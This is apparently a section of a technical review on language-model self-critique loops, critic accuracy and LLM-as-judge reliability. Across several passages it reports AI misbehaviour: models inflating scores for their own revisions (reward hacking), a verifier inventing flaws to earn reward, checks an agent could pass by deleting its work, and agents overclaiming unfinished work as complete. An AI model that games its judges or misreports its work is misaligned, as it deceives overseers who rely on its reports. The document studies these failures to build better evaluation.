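In 2023, Tyen and colleagues tested finding errors and fixing them separately. Google's PaLM 2 wrote step-by-step solutions to five kinds of puzzle, such as putting words in alphabetical order. Human annotators marked the first wrong step in each solution, except for one kind of puzzle, where a program did it. Five models then tried to find that step. The best of them, GPT-4, was correct on 52.9% of the solutions. The annotators agreed with one another almost perfectly, though they had no special expertise.

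To test repair, the researchers deleted the step marked as the mistake and everything after it, then had PaLM 2 continue from there. This corrected 18% to 44% of the wrong answers, depending on the puzzle. Restarting from a random step corrected 5% to 22%, so knowing the mistake's location roughly doubled the number of repairs on most puzzles.

Tyen and colleagues concluded that finding mistakes was the main bottleneck. Fixing them was also hard, because more than half of the wrong answers to every puzzle stayed wrong even when PaLM 2 restarted from the right place. However, PaLM 2 had only one new attempt, and results from a model that old are weak evidence about current ones. A follow-up, *LLMs cannot spot math errors* (2025), found that models were poor at locating errors even when given the reference solution.

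### Planting a defect

Suppose the property manager has 40 notes to tenants that meet every requirement. She copies each one and adds one defect to the copy, such as a wrong hour or a missing phone number. A critic then reads all 80 notes. It flags 32 of the 40 faulty copies, so its **recall** is 80%. It also flags 10 of the 40 originals, so its **false-alarm rate** is 25%.

Both numbers matter because a critic that flags everything has perfect recall. Subtracting the false-alarm rate from recall gives that critic a score of zero and the manager's critic 0.55. Even the manager's critic could do harm in a loop that starts with mostly good drafts. If 90 of 100 drafts are sound, it will flag 8 of the 10 faulty ones and about 22 of the sound ones, so almost three quarters of the drafts it flags will be sound.

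Published results vary widely in how many defects models catch and how often they raise false alarms. In *A Human-in-the-Loop, LLM-Centered Architecture for Knowledge-Graph Question Answering* (2026), Claude 3.7 Sonnet flagged 64 of 75 faulty database queries, but also 5 of 15 correct ones. Another model, o3-mini, flagged none of the correct queries, but 15 is a small sample, so its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 18%. The reviewer in *On the LLM Verification for Argument Graph Generation* (2026) found nearly all the planted defects in argument diagrams and objected to 11 of 112 correct diagrams. The two critics in *From Prose to Properties* (2026) raised no false alarms on 19 sound research claims, but one caught only 61.8% of 553 planted faults and the other, which could use a calculator, caught 57.7%. An ordinary program with the same evidence caught all 553.

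A critic's measured recall depends on which defects the tester plants. *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model* (2026) describes an auditor that found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 runs. All three misses were on the same medical model, which had the smallest planted reversal. Recall on obvious faults may therefore be a poor guide to recall on subtle ones. Planting defects also can't show how many others exist of kinds nobody has thought of.

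A critic can also flag a faulty note for the wrong reason, for example by complaining about the tone when the hours are wrong. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) counts a catch only if the critic identifies the planted fault, and compares each faulty document with a matching one that has no faults.

Sometimes a critic finds a defect but accepts the work anyway. *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology* (2026) tested models on falsified definitions of technical terms. Claude Opus 4.6 frequently recognised what was missing from a definition but still accepted it. A loop that revises only rejected work would leave such a defect in place, even though the model had found it.

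### Showing the model the checklist

RefineBench, the set of 1,000 problems with checklists, provides the most detailed comparison of revision with different amounts of help. Lee and colleagues had each model write a first draft and revise it up to four times. In the unaided condition, a model could stop early if it judged its answer complete. In a second condition, two of the models were given the full checklist while revising. In a third, the models were told after each turn which items they had failed.

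| Full-pass rate | First draft | After one revision | At the fifth turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, unaided | 29.5% | 30.7% | 31.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, shown the checklist | 29.5% | 70.7% | 75.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, told which items it failed | 29.5% | 76.4% | 94.7% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, unaided | 4.7% | 4.8% | 4.6% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, shown the checklist | 4.7% | 45.0% | 48.2% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, told which items it failed | 4.7% | 43.2% | 69.7% |

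Other models, all from 2025 or earlier, show the same contrast. Unaided revision changed their full-pass rates by −2.5 to +2.6 points. Telling Claude Opus 4.1 which items it had failed raised its rate from 18.7% to 98.4%. The much smaller Llama 3.1 8B reached only 30.1% with the same help, so it had trouble fixing defects as well as finding them.

Lee and colleagues conclude that some models can refine their work but fail to identify what needs fixing. This fits the scores, but it overstates the models' failure to notice errors, because a checklist also tells the model what the graders want. For example, a model may leave the medical phone number out of the tenants' note because the manager asked for a short note. If it adds the number after seeing item 4, it has learned something about what the manager wants, and the repair doesn't show that it had overlooked a mistake.

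After one revision, telling a model which items its draft failed was not much more useful than giving it the full checklist and leaving it to find the failures itself. Gemini's rate was only 5.7 points higher with the list of failed items, and Llama's was slightly lower. Finding the failures therefore doesn't seem to be the main difficulty at this stage, and most of the early gain seems to come from knowing the requirements. The gap widens in later turns, when the third condition gives the model fresh verdicts on each revision.

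Some checklist items may also give away part of the answer, since models wrote many of them from reference answers. A useful control would be to show the model the checklist before its first draft, similar to the control in Huang and colleagues' rerun of the concept-coverage task. Seeing the checklist might account for much of Gemini's rise to 75.8%.

The 94.7% is only the share of answers that GPT-4.1 accepted when it scored the revisions, and GPT-4.1 had also decided which items had failed. Its verdicts agreed with people's 90% of the time.

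In another condition, Lee and colleagues revealed only half of the checklist (for example, five of ten items). The models handled the revealed items well but still struggled with the rest. The checklist is therefore unlikely to have helped merely by prompting a more careful second attempt, because that should have improved the hidden half too. The result doesn't show whether the models overlooked real errors in the hidden half or had no way to guess what those items were.

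### Early stopping, law and lost answers

The models often stopped revising while their answers still had defects. When revising unaided, they stopped around the third or fourth turn on average, although no model's full-pass rate reached 32%. Proprietary reasoning models stopped sooner than open ones. Models that revised for longer tended to score lower, perhaps because weaker models kept revising for longer.

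Law was an exception to the small gains. Unaided revision raised Claude Opus 4.1's full-pass rate on law problems by 7.8 points and Gemini 2.5 Pro's by 5.0. A bar examiner's expectations may be easier to anticipate than an unfamiliar grader's. But there are only 142 law problems, so the gains amount to about eleven and seven problems, and they stand out among results for many models and subjects. For GPT-5, revision worked poorly in law and better in mathematics and statistics.

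DeepSeek-R1's nearly constant full-pass rate, 8.1% at first and 7.9% at the end, hides large losses. The share of checklist items it met fell from 44.8% to 34.5%, and most of the damage came in the second revision. Lee and colleagues' counts of changes, which appear to be per item, imply these rates:

| DeepSeek-R1, unaided | Correction rate | Corruption rate |
|---|---|---|
| First revision | 3% | 6% |
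| Second revision | 14% | 43% |

Most of the lost items must have belonged to answers that were already failing something else, or the full-pass rate would have dropped too. The model also used about 70% fewer reasoning tokens after the first turn. By the third turn, it was mostly checking its existing answer for consistency and no longer looking for a better one.

### Locating the wrong step without help

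In the experiments above, the researchers supplied the location or the list. *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* tests whether a model can locate its own errors if it writes its reasoning as separate steps. The model names the first step it thinks is wrong, the system deletes everything from that step on, and the model continues from there. The tests covered eight open models with 3 to 120 billion parameters on six reasoning benchmarks.

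When an answer key told the models which answers were wrong, they went back far enough to remove the first error 60% to 80% of the time. With ordinary, unbroken reasoning, they did so only 30% to 45% of the time. A restart from an error-free point was two to four times as likely to reach the right answer, and the method as a whole raised accuracy by 20% to 40%. The figures for locating the first error are approximate because the reference was a consensus of three stronger models, which all named the same step in only 51% of cases. The answer key also helped by ending the loop as soon as an answer was right.

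The results were much worse when the models had to decide for themselves whether an answer was wrong. They flagged 68.3% of the wrong answers and 33.1% of the right ones. The loop then corrected 6.2% of the wrong answers and broke 10.9% of the right ones. By Reitich's break-even condition, a loop with those rates helps only if fewer than about 36% of the answers are right to begin with.

False alarms explain why the loop broke correct answers, but not why it corrected so few wrong ones. The models flagged most of the wrong answers, so they must have failed to fix many of the answers they correctly flagged. Detecting that an answer is wrong is evidently easier than finding the faulty step and replacing it with a better one.

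Running more checks didn't solve the problem. When the loop revised an answer only if all nine checks rejected it, the false-alarm rate fell to 5.4%, but recall also fell, to 34.7%. The loop still broke 6.0% of right answers and fixed only 3.5% of wrong ones.

A simple safeguard worked better. It returned the first answer when the model rejected an answer but couldn't name a wrong step, or when the model was still rejecting its answers as the rounds ran out. The loop had turned 51.3% of initially right answers wrong in the first situation and 77.4% in the second. The safeguard produced a net gain at nearly every round.

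### When the verdict is right but the repair fails

A loop can also fail after the critic has identified an unmet requirement. Meng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied this in interactive web pages in *Learning the Loop, Not Just the Page*. Their critic read the requirements and the page's source code but never ran the page. They then tested the draft and the revision in a browser, so they could trace each failure to the critic or the reviser.

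Some of the criticism was false. On a page for sharing chat messages, the critic reported that selecting messages was broken because a hidden checkbox was out of date, but selection used another mechanism and worked. The reviser updated the checkbox and nothing broke, but false complaints are risky in this system because the prompt required the reviser to delete and rewrite the code for every flagged feature.

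In other cases, the advice was incomplete or aimed at the wrong fault. On a page for editing many items at once, the critic noticed that a click handler was missing, and the reviser added it. But a second bug, which the critic hadn't mentioned, still cleared the checkbox at the top of the list.

The reviser also caused regressions. On a page of trending topics, the critic correctly identified that users couldn't see which topics they had liked. The reviser's code for adding this mixed up one user's like with the total number of likes, and the like counter, which had worked before, stopped updating correctly.

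The most informative example is a pair of critiques of the same draft, a page for signing petitions. Both gave the same verdict on every requirement, and both correctly reported that signing was broken. Only one identified the cause, and only the revision based on that critique worked. The two critiques would have scored the same on recall and false alarms. Meng and colleagues chose these cases as illustrations, so they don't show how common each failure is.

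### Does training help?

Researchers first trained critics mainly to help people check a model's work. Saunders and colleagues did this in 2022 in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, and McAleese and colleagues followed in 2024 with CriticGPT, which they trained to catch bugs in model-written code. Training a model to correct itself is harder, partly because the model can learn to write a better first answer and then leave it unchanged when revising.

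SCoRe (Kumar and colleagues, 2024) used reinforcement learning to train a model through rewards for its own successive answers to the same question. Kumar and colleagues found that models typically fail to learn real self-correction just by imitating examples of it.

In *S²R*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) combined the two methods. They first trained small models to imitate about 3,000 to 4,600 worked examples in which a model makes an attempt, checks it and tries again. They then used reinforcement learning with one of two rewards. The first gave +1 if the final answer was right and −1 otherwise. The second scored every step, giving +1 for a correct attempt and +1 for a check that reached the correct verdict.

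On a benchmark of 500 mathematics problems, Qwen2.5-Math-7B rose from 51.0% to 81.6% after imitation training and to 84.4% after reinforcement learning with the first reward. Most of that rise probably has little to do with self-correction, because the same model reached 80.2% after training on an equal amount of ordinary long reasoning, and its developer's instruction-trained version scores 83.2%. The changes between first and final answers are better evidence of self-correction. Ma and colleagues report that reinforcement learning with either reward increased the share of wrong answers corrected and reduced the share of right answers changed to wrong ones.

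In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained a model to criticise mathematical proofs. When they asked an earlier version to write a proof and review it, the model tended to call the proof correct even when a separate verifier easily found flaws. They had trained the verifier on proofs that experts scored 0, 0.5 or 1, rewarding it more the closer its score came to the expert's. The verifier could still earn this reward by giving a flawed proof the right score while inventing the flaw, so they multiplied the reward by a second checker's rating of whether the reported flaws were real.

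The model that wrote the proofs was rewarded for both the proof and its review of the proof:

R = 0.76 × (proof score) + 0.24 × (review score).

A model that submits a worthless proof scores 0.24 if it accurately reports the flaws and 0 if it calls the proof perfect. A perfect proof with an accurate review scores 1, so the model does best by finding and fixing its errors before it submits.

Up to seven rounds of self-review substantially improved proofs for olympiad problems. But the final version of the verifier graded those proofs, and the same kind of model had supplied the training reward, so some of the improvement may reflect skill at satisfying the verifier. Human experts graded the competition proofs and confirmed that five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad were completely solved. To produce those proofs, the system started with 64 proofs per problem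 and 64 reviews of each, then refined the best for up to 16 rounds. The experts' grades show that the whole system works, but not how much one model's review of its own draft contributes.

Work in 2026 extended this kind of training to images and web pages. *Learning Self-Correction in Vision-Language Models via Rollout Augmentation* (2026) makes training examples by pairing a model's wrong answers with its right answers to the same question. *MM-ReCoder* (2026) trains models to write code that reproduces a chart and then revise that code, and reports that the models' first drafts also improved.

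Meng and colleagues trained one model to write web pages, criticise them and revise them. At first, they rewarded the critic only for its verdicts, using recall minus the false-alarm rate. After 15 updates, they added a reward for how much the revisions improved on the draft. The results for a model with 9 billion parameters show where the gains came from:

| | WebRise: draft | WebRise: revision | WebGen-Bench: draft | WebGen-Bench: revision |
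|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, with critique | 30.2 | 32.8 | 23.5 | 31.1 |
| Trained to write and revise, no critique | 35.6 | 40.0 | 22.6 | 26.7 |
| Trained to write, criticise and revise | 39.1 | 41.5 | 34.2 | 38.9 |

The fully trained model has the best final scores on both benchmarks, mostly because it writes better drafts. Revision raised its WebRise score by 2.4 points, about as much as before training, and its WebGen-Bench score by 4.7 points, less than before training. The smaller gain on WebGen-Bench may only reflect the better drafts.

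To isolate the critic's effect, Meng and colleagues paired versions of the model from different stages of training, with one writing and revising the page and the other critiquing it. Critics from later in training led to better final pages, whichever version did the writing and revising. This is more direct evidence that training improved the criticism itself, although the test used only WebRise, and the training rewards came from the same style of browser test.

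## Who should judge whether a revision meets the requirements?

Correction rates and full-pass rates are only as reliable as the judge used to measure them. The most convenient judge is the model that wrote the work, because it is already running and has the task in its context, but there is a good deal of evidence against using it.

### When the author grades its own revisions

*Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (Pan, He and colleagues, 2024) describes an early experiment in which GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 edited 23 college application essays, with the same model as both author and judge. In each of five rounds, the judge scored the essay from 1 to 10 for grammar, depth, detail, style and overall quality and suggested changes, and the author then rewrote it. Three people also graded each version against the same rubric. The researchers had first tested these graders on essays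 of known quality. They shuffled all the versions and never gave one grader two versions of the same essay.

GPT-3.5 and human raters gave the original essays similar scores. As the essays were revised, the model's scores rose well above the human ones, and in the last round the model's scores levelled off while the human scores fell. The two agreed closely only on grammar and punctuation. On the other three qualities, the human scores stopped rising after one round or eventually dropped. The gap was smaller for GPT-4, and people rated its later revisions more highly.

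A second GPT-3.5 judge, which received one essay at a time and none of the earlier conversation, gave scores close to the human ones. The inflation therefore seems to come from judging inside the revision conversation. This supports giving the judge a fresh context, as Anthropic's service does. The gap between model and human scores was also no longer statistically significant when the author and judge received different numbers of earlier rounds, but with only 23 essays, the study could have missed a smaller gap.

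Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Pride and Prejudice*, ran the self-critique loop for ten rounds on translation and other tasks. Each translation started at 0 and lost five points for each major error and one for each minor error, with a minimum score of −25. A graduate student scored 50 Yoruba-to-English translations from each of three models, before and after the ten rounds. GPT-4 overrated its translations by 8.06 points at first and by 14.6 at the end, and Gemini's overestimate grew from 9.62 to 17.6. The student's scores showed no measurable improvement.

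One sentence described mice that used to be diabetic but no longer were. GPT-4 translated this as four rats "without diabetes that have developed diabetes". Two revisions changed "at this point" to "presently" and "added" to "elaborated", but the translation still described the rats as diabetic. GPT-4's score for its own translation rose from −11 to a perfect 0, while the human score remained −11.

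Part of this inflation probably came from the loop's rule of keeping a revision only if the model scored it higher than the previous version. When scores contain random error, that rule favours versions that scored too high by chance, so the overestimate can grow even if the judge has no bias towards its own work. Scoring the surviving version again from scratch removes this part of the overestimate.

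Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, had revisions rescored by judges that had given no feedback on them. A model revised 40 research proposals for six rounds, using feedback from a judge that started fresh each time, and scores rose by 0.30 standard deviations. Judges from another model family rated these revisions only 0.06 standard deviations above revisions made without a judge's feedback, a difference that could be chance. The experiment therefore showed no sign that the reviser had learned to please one particular judge, but it could rule out only effects of about 0.26 standard deviations or more. All the judges were models, so the test would have missed revisions that impressed every model without being any better.

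### Favouritism and shared blind spots

A model can overrate its own work because it favours text like its own, or because it can't detect the kinds of mistakes it makes. Any unrelated judge would remove the favouritism, but it would catch the missed mistakes only if it makes different ones itself.

Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, tested whether models favour their own outputs even when judging against a checklist. They used yes-or-no items whose true answers a program could determine. Some came from IFEval, the benchmark of checkable instructions, and others were 5,685 software tests from LiveCodeBench. For only the items that an output had failed, they measured how often each of 12 judges marked the item as met. They then divided each judge's rate for its own outputs by its rate for outputs from unrelated models,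 so a ratio of 1 means no self-preference.

| Judge | IFEval | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.47 | 20.15 |
| GPT-oss-120B | 1.30 | 5.97 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.98 | 1.78 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 1.12 | 1.34 |
| Qwen 3 235B | 1.30 | 0.83 |

Only two of the 12 judges had a ratio reliably above 1 on IFEval, but most did on LiveCodeBench. GPT-5 had a ratio of 20 on LiveCodeBench even though it was the most accurate judge there, with 97% of its verdicts correct. Its ratio is presumably so large partly because it passed very few of the other models' failures.

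Another possible explanation is that a strong model's failures are hard for any judge to spot. Pombal and colleagues checked this by grouping outputs according to how accurately all 12 judges had graded them. GPT-5's ratio was 14, 15 and 7 in the three harder groups and 0 in the easiest, so general difficulty explains only some of the effect. But this check doesn't show whether the rest is favouritism or a blind spot peculiar to GPT-5. If GPT-5 misreads a problem when writing a program, it may well make the same mistake when predicting whether the program passes a test.

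When checklist items are more subjective, a model's bias toward its own answers can change rankings. On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with checklists, GPT-5 scored its own answers about 4 points out of 100 higher than a vote of five judges did, after adjusting for its general leniency. Gemma 3 4B scored its own nearly 11 points higher. The bias was stronger on items about communication and emergency referrals than on items about following instructions.

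A judge that makes the same errors as the model it grades can misgrade answers without any favouritism. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) effectively used each judge's own answers to multiple-choice questions as the answer key. It found that judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, because they gave credit for any wrong answer they had also chosen, and underrated models more accurate than themselves. The overrating was strongest for models from the judge's own provider. *Do Before You Judge* (2025) similarly found that models graded other models' answers more accurately on questions they had answered correctly themselves.

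A judge can also misgrade work from a model unrelated to it. In *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots* (Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju, 2026), OpenAI's GPT-4o mini graded answers to school mathematics problems from Qwen2.5 models of different sizes. It accepted 12% of the wrong answers from the smallest model, which has 0.5 billion parameters, and 55% of those from the 14-billion-parameter model, probably because better models make subtler mistakes. A judge that worked well may therefore be too weak once a better model replaces the one it was grading.

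### How a judge's errors can look like progress

Wu and colleagues' formula implies that a judge's score can rise even when a revision repairs nothing. Suppose a batch of tenants' notes meets 300 of its 400 requirements, or 75%. A judge that accepts 95% of the met requirements and 30% of the unmet ones counts 285 + 30 = 315 as met, or 78.75%. If a revision only makes the failures more persuasive, so that the judge accepts half of the unmet requirements, the count rises to 285 + 50 = 335, or 83.75%, an increase of five percentage points.

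False acceptance can rise even when the reviser makes genuine repairs. In the drafts, the judge flagged 70 of the 100 unmet requirements and missed 30. If the reviser repairs 40 of the 70, 60 defects remain, and the judge still misses the same 30. Its false acceptance rate rises from 30% to 50% because the loop removed only defects that the judge could detect. The notes now meet 340 requirements (85%), but the judge counts about 353 (88.25%) as met.

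Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend working backwards from the reported share to the true one. With A for the share the judge accepts and f for its false acceptance rate, as before, and s for the share of met requirements it accepts, the true share is

Q = (A − f)/(s − f).

For the drafts, this gives (0.7875 − 0.30)/(0.95 − 0.30) = 0.75, which is correct. For the revision that repaired nothing, it gives (0.8375 − 0.50)/(0.95 − 0.50) = 0.75, also correct. The judge's error rates have to be measured separately on drafts and revisions, because using the drafts' 0.30 for the revision would give 0.827. That is an apparent gain of 7.7 points, which is further from the true gain of zero than the five points measured without any correction.

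Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, reports a real case of this mistake, though the comparison is between two models rather than two versions. Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B on a set of biology questions, but Mistral Large judged it to be 12.7 points behind. Correcting the scores with the same error rates for both models put Gemma 33 points behind, with a 95% interval from 19 to 49. The correction made the result less accurate while making it look conclusive.

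The quantity s − f, known as Youden's J, is the same measure as a critic's recall minus its false-alarm rate. In Fiedler's biology test, J was 0.38 for Qwen's answers but only 0.09 for Gemma's. The correction divides by J, so a small J magnifies every other error. With separate error rates for each model, the estimated difference between the models was near zero, but its interval ran from −64 to +53 points. Another method starts from the experts' verdicts on a sample and uses the judge only to adjust them. It correctly put Gemma ahead, though by 14.9 points. Researchers with a judge this poor should either weaken their claim or find a better judge.

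A team that sees only the judge's verdicts can't tell how many wrong answers the judge accepts. Rajput and colleagues built a system that used GPT-4o mini as the judge. It delivered the answers the judge accepted, replaced the rest with a teacher model's answers, and retrained the original model on the replacements. About 3% of the delivered answers were wrong in every round according to the judge, but the true figure ranged from 14% to 32%.

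### Does a second model help?

An obvious remedy is to require approval from two judges. If judges i and j accept faulty work at rates f_i and f_j and their errors are unrelated, both accept it at the rate f_i × f_j. Two judges that each accept 30% of faulty work would then let only 9% through. Gao and colleagues add the term that this calculation leaves out:

P(both accept | faulty) = f_i f_j + D_ij.

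D_ij is positive when the two judges tend to accept the same faulty work. If D_ij is 0.10, the pair accepts 19% of faulty work. If it is 0.21, the pair accepts 30%, the same as the first judge would alone.

Researchers compared three judges on 2,700 revised programs written by Qwen2.5-7B. The judges were a fresh copy of the same model, the larger Qwen2.5-14B, and DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B. The researchers set each judge's threshold so that it accepted 70% of the programs. Wrong programs made up 5.0% of those accepted by the smaller Qwen judge, 4.1% of those accepted by the larger one, and 24.0% of those accepted by DeepSeek. Among wrong programs, the two Qwen judges' verdicts had a correlation of 0.641, while DeepSeek's correlations with them were close to zero (−0.072 and 0.021).

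About 30% of all the programs were wrong, which is enough to estimate what each pair would let through:

| Judges that must accept | Wrong programs accepted if errors were unrelated | Wrong programs accepted, allowing for dependence |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 14B alone | – | about 10% |
| Qwen 14B and Qwen 7B | about 1% | about 7% |
| Qwen 14B and DeepSeek | about 5% | about 6% |

A second judge has to be competent as well as different from the first. The two Qwen judges together perform far worse than multiplying their individual error rates would suggest. DeepSeek's errors are nearly independent of theirs, but adding it works only slightly better because it accepts more than half of the wrong programs by itself. It also rejects about a quarter of the right ones, compared with about 4% for Qwen 14B.

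These numbers are rough, because the interval for the Qwen correlation runs from 0.10 to 0.94 and many of the 2,700 programs were identical. When Gao and colleagues counted each distinct program once, the gap between the judges was much smaller. Of the programs each judge accepted, 40.0% and 38.7% were wrong for the Qwen judges and 47.2% for DeepSeek.

Newer and better judges also share errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 pick the better of two answers in 400 pairs. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, and they made the same error together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. The usual formula for the effective number of independent judges, where ρ is the average correlation, is

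n_eff = n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ).

For these three judges, the formula gives 3/(1 + 2 × 0.56), or about 1.4 independent judges. A panel of ten judges built from five small open models was equivalent to about 3.5. This number measures how much certainty a panel's agreement adds, not how accurate its majority vote will be. The three strong judges' majority vote was right 93.3% of the time, slightly better than their individual average of 92%.

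Using judges from different providers made little difference. Strong judges from different companies had an average error correlation of 0.42, against 0.40 among three Gemini models. The correlation between strong judges and small open ones was only 0.07, but a mixed panel's vote was right only 91.5% of the time. Even a different kind of system may not help much. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with decision models, which are cheaper and faster, and found that the two made largely the same mistakes on checklist items. Some of these apparent mistakes may be faults in the items, such as leaving out an unwritten convention that the human raters followed.

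The best evidence for using another model as the judge comes from *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025), which tested 37 models on nine benchmarks. It defines verifier gain as the share of accepted answers that are right minus the share of all answers that are right. In the example with 400 requirements, the judge of the drafts accepted 315 as met, and 285 of those were. That is 90.5%, so the gain over the starting 75% is 15.5 points. In the paper's experiments, models gained least from checking their own answers and most when a model from another family checked them. Judges accepted more wrong answers when their own solutions were more similar to those of the model they were checking.

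Recent reasoning models gained almost nothing from checking themselves, possibly because they had already checked their work in their original answers. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of Qwen3's original answers and in 1% to 2% of those from Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. Judges helped more on logic puzzles and mathematics than on factual questions, where checking an answer takes the same knowledge as giving it.

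Some of the measured advantage of outside judges may be an artefact of judging weaker models. When a strong model judges models from other families, many of them are weaker than it is, so their outputs contain more mistakes, and more obvious ones, than its own. A fairer test for a particular loop is to run both candidate judges on the same outputs from the model that writes the drafts.

### Qualifying a judge

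The only way to know any judge's error rates is to compare its verdicts with those of experts. The experts need to label requirements from both drafts and revisions, and the sample must contain enough unmet requirements. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) audited a judge that decided whether recommended products existed in a catalogue. For one catalogue, the labelled sample contained only three products that didn't exist, and three of the four corrected scores came out below zero, which is impossible for a share.

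A single agreement figure can hide a high error rate on one type of case. In *Reasoning without Gold Standards* (2026), a judge of mathematical translations agreed with human annotators 88.7% of the time. Its false-positive rate was only 2.9%, but its false-negative rate was 72.1%. Overall agreement was still high because false negatives can occur only in positive cases, which made up about an eighth of the sample. A report on a judge should therefore give both error rates, for drafts and for revisions.

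Experts may have to label more items than a small project can pay for. If they labelled 100 met and 100 unmet requirements from the drafts, and as many from the revisions, to correct the judge in the 400-requirement example, the corrected change between versions would have a margin of about 11 points either way, by Lee, Zeng and colleagues' formula for uncertainty. That margin would remain however many other items the judge scored. If the experts instead labelled 200 random requirements from each version, without the judge, the margin would be about 8.5 points. A judge this weak doesn't help measure change, but a better one can, because its verdicts on thousands of items add useful information.

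The experts shouldn't know which version they are reading. A grader who knows a note is the third attempt may expect it to be better, so the manager should shuffle the versions and remove version numbers and change notes. Labellers also shouldn't see the judge's verdict while they work. The form in the catalogue audit displayed the verdict, and *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* acknowledges that this would bias the labels towards it.

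Model judges need similar protection. When Zhang and Yang attached a list of another proposal's defects to each sound research proposal, Qwen 3.5's scores fell by almost a full point and Qwen 3.6's fell by 0.3. The critic's complaints could mislead a judge in the same way, so the judge should get only the work, the requirements and any sources it needs to check them.

Judges in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) were much more accurate when they could see the source document. Their balanced accuracy was at least 0.775 with the document and at most 0.587 without it, where guessing would score 0.5. A more expensive model without the document never did as well as a cheaper one that had it. Likewise, a judge needs the fact sheet to tell whether the tenants' note makes an unsupported claim.

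### Breaking the work on purpose

Programs that judge revisions also need to be tested. In *Bounded Loops*, Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026) tested the checking programs in their own catalogue of agent loops by damaging finished work and running the checks again. They found 47 faulty checks in code they had already reviewed and released.

A common fault is a check that passes when there is nothing to check. A program that searches a missing file for errors finds none, so an agent could pass the check by deleting its work. In a subtler case, a program meant to catch invented legal citations took its search pattern from a list of known citations, so it did not check invented citations to any series of law reports missing from the list.

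The way the damaged examples are made affects what they reveal, because people who write a check tend to think of the failures they have already guarded against. Bhardwaj and colleagues therefore made edits using code that had no access to the checks, and asked five models to design further damage after reading only a description of each loop's purpose. They knew before running any check that each edit broke the work, so no one had to decide afterwards whether a missed edit should count.

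After the researchers repaired the checks, none of 209 damaged outputs passed. But they had used the same set of damage to find the faults in the checks, so this result didn't show how well the checks would catch other kinds. When they froze the checks and tried new kinds of damage, 23.3% of the damaged outputs passed. A project should set aside some kinds of damage until its checks are final.

This method also can't expose faults in the machinery that reads the work, because it damages only the work itself. A later audit found three such faults, all in checks that relied on information supplied by the thing they were checking. For instance, one record of which check had run was based on information from the check itself.

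Testing a judge model qualifies only the version tested. When Zhang and Yang replaced Mistral Small 3.1 with version 3.2, the new judge gave 93% of research proposals the same score, and 59% of the proposals in the top 30% changed. It still wrote a specific and sensible assessment of each proposal, so reading a few of them would not have revealed the problem. Rewording the prompt restored part of the spread of scores. Zhang and Yang propose checking about 200 of a new version's verdicts on proposals of known quality before using it to score anything important. The judge should also stay the same throughout a comparison of drafts and revisions.

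### Programs, people or models

| Judge | Cost | Reach | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program | Some effort to write, almost nothing to run | Conditions that someone can express in code | Passes failures that its author didn't anticipate, including missing work |
| Person | Slow and expensive for every verdict | Nearly any requirement, including tone | Differs from other people and changes standards over time |
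| Model | Cheap for every verdict, expensive to qualify | Any requirement in words, if it has the sources | Accepts persuasive failures and shares blind spots with the author |

Bhardwaj and colleagues found that most requirements in their catalogue that sounded like matters of judgement could be rewritten as exact checks that a program can run. In the catalogue audit, a simple rule that compared the words in product names did slightly better than the model judge on one dataset.

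People remain the standard for judging everything else, but a few dozen judgments are too few to confirm a small difference. In *Pairing Expert Critique with LLM-Driven Refinement* (2026), experts chose the best of several versions of an answer and said whether it needed more work. They said that 52% of the winning critique-based revisions needed no more work, compared with 42% of the winning originals. The association between the version and whether it needed more work had a p-value of 0.55, so the ten-point difference is no evidence that the critique helped.

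Using a stronger model as the judge reduces false acceptance, but it can increase false rejection. On hard mathematics problems, Rajput and colleagues found that GPT-4o mini accepted 42% of the wrong answers and GPT-4.1 only about 5%. But GPT-4.1 rejected 46% of all answers when only 39% were wrong, so it rejected roughly one right answer in seven. In a loop, each false rejection sends a right answer back for revision.

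The three kinds of judge can share one checklist. For the tenants' note, a program can check the date, hours, building, phone number and word count. A model with the fact sheet can look for unsupported claims, and the manager can label a sample of its verdicts. If a program and a model both check the same requirement, the work should pass only when both accept it. The model then can't pass work the program rejects, however persuasive the text is. It can still wrongly reject work the program accepts, so the manager needs to track how often that happens.

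## How often do models report unfinished work as complete?

A judge that examines the work can find a defect no matter how the agent describes it. On long tasks, though, people often read only the agent's summary, which can be wrong even when the work is good. A loop may also stop because the agent reports in that summary that the task is finished.

Suppose the property manager asks an agent to check the phone numbers in 40 old notes to tenants. The agent's log shows which notes it opened, and its closing message may or may not declare the job complete:

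| | Declared complete | Not declared complete |
|---|---|---|
| Opened all 40 notes | Accurate report | Needless caution |
| Opened 30 notes | Overclaim | Admission if the message mentions the gap, omission if it doesn't |

An **overclaim** is a report of doing or finishing work that is contradicted by the model's record of actions, such as "I checked all 40 notes" when the log shows 30. An **omission** leaves the unfinished work unmentioned without making a false claim, as in "I corrected two wrong numbers." An **admission** discloses the unfinished work, as in "I haven't checked the ten notes from December."

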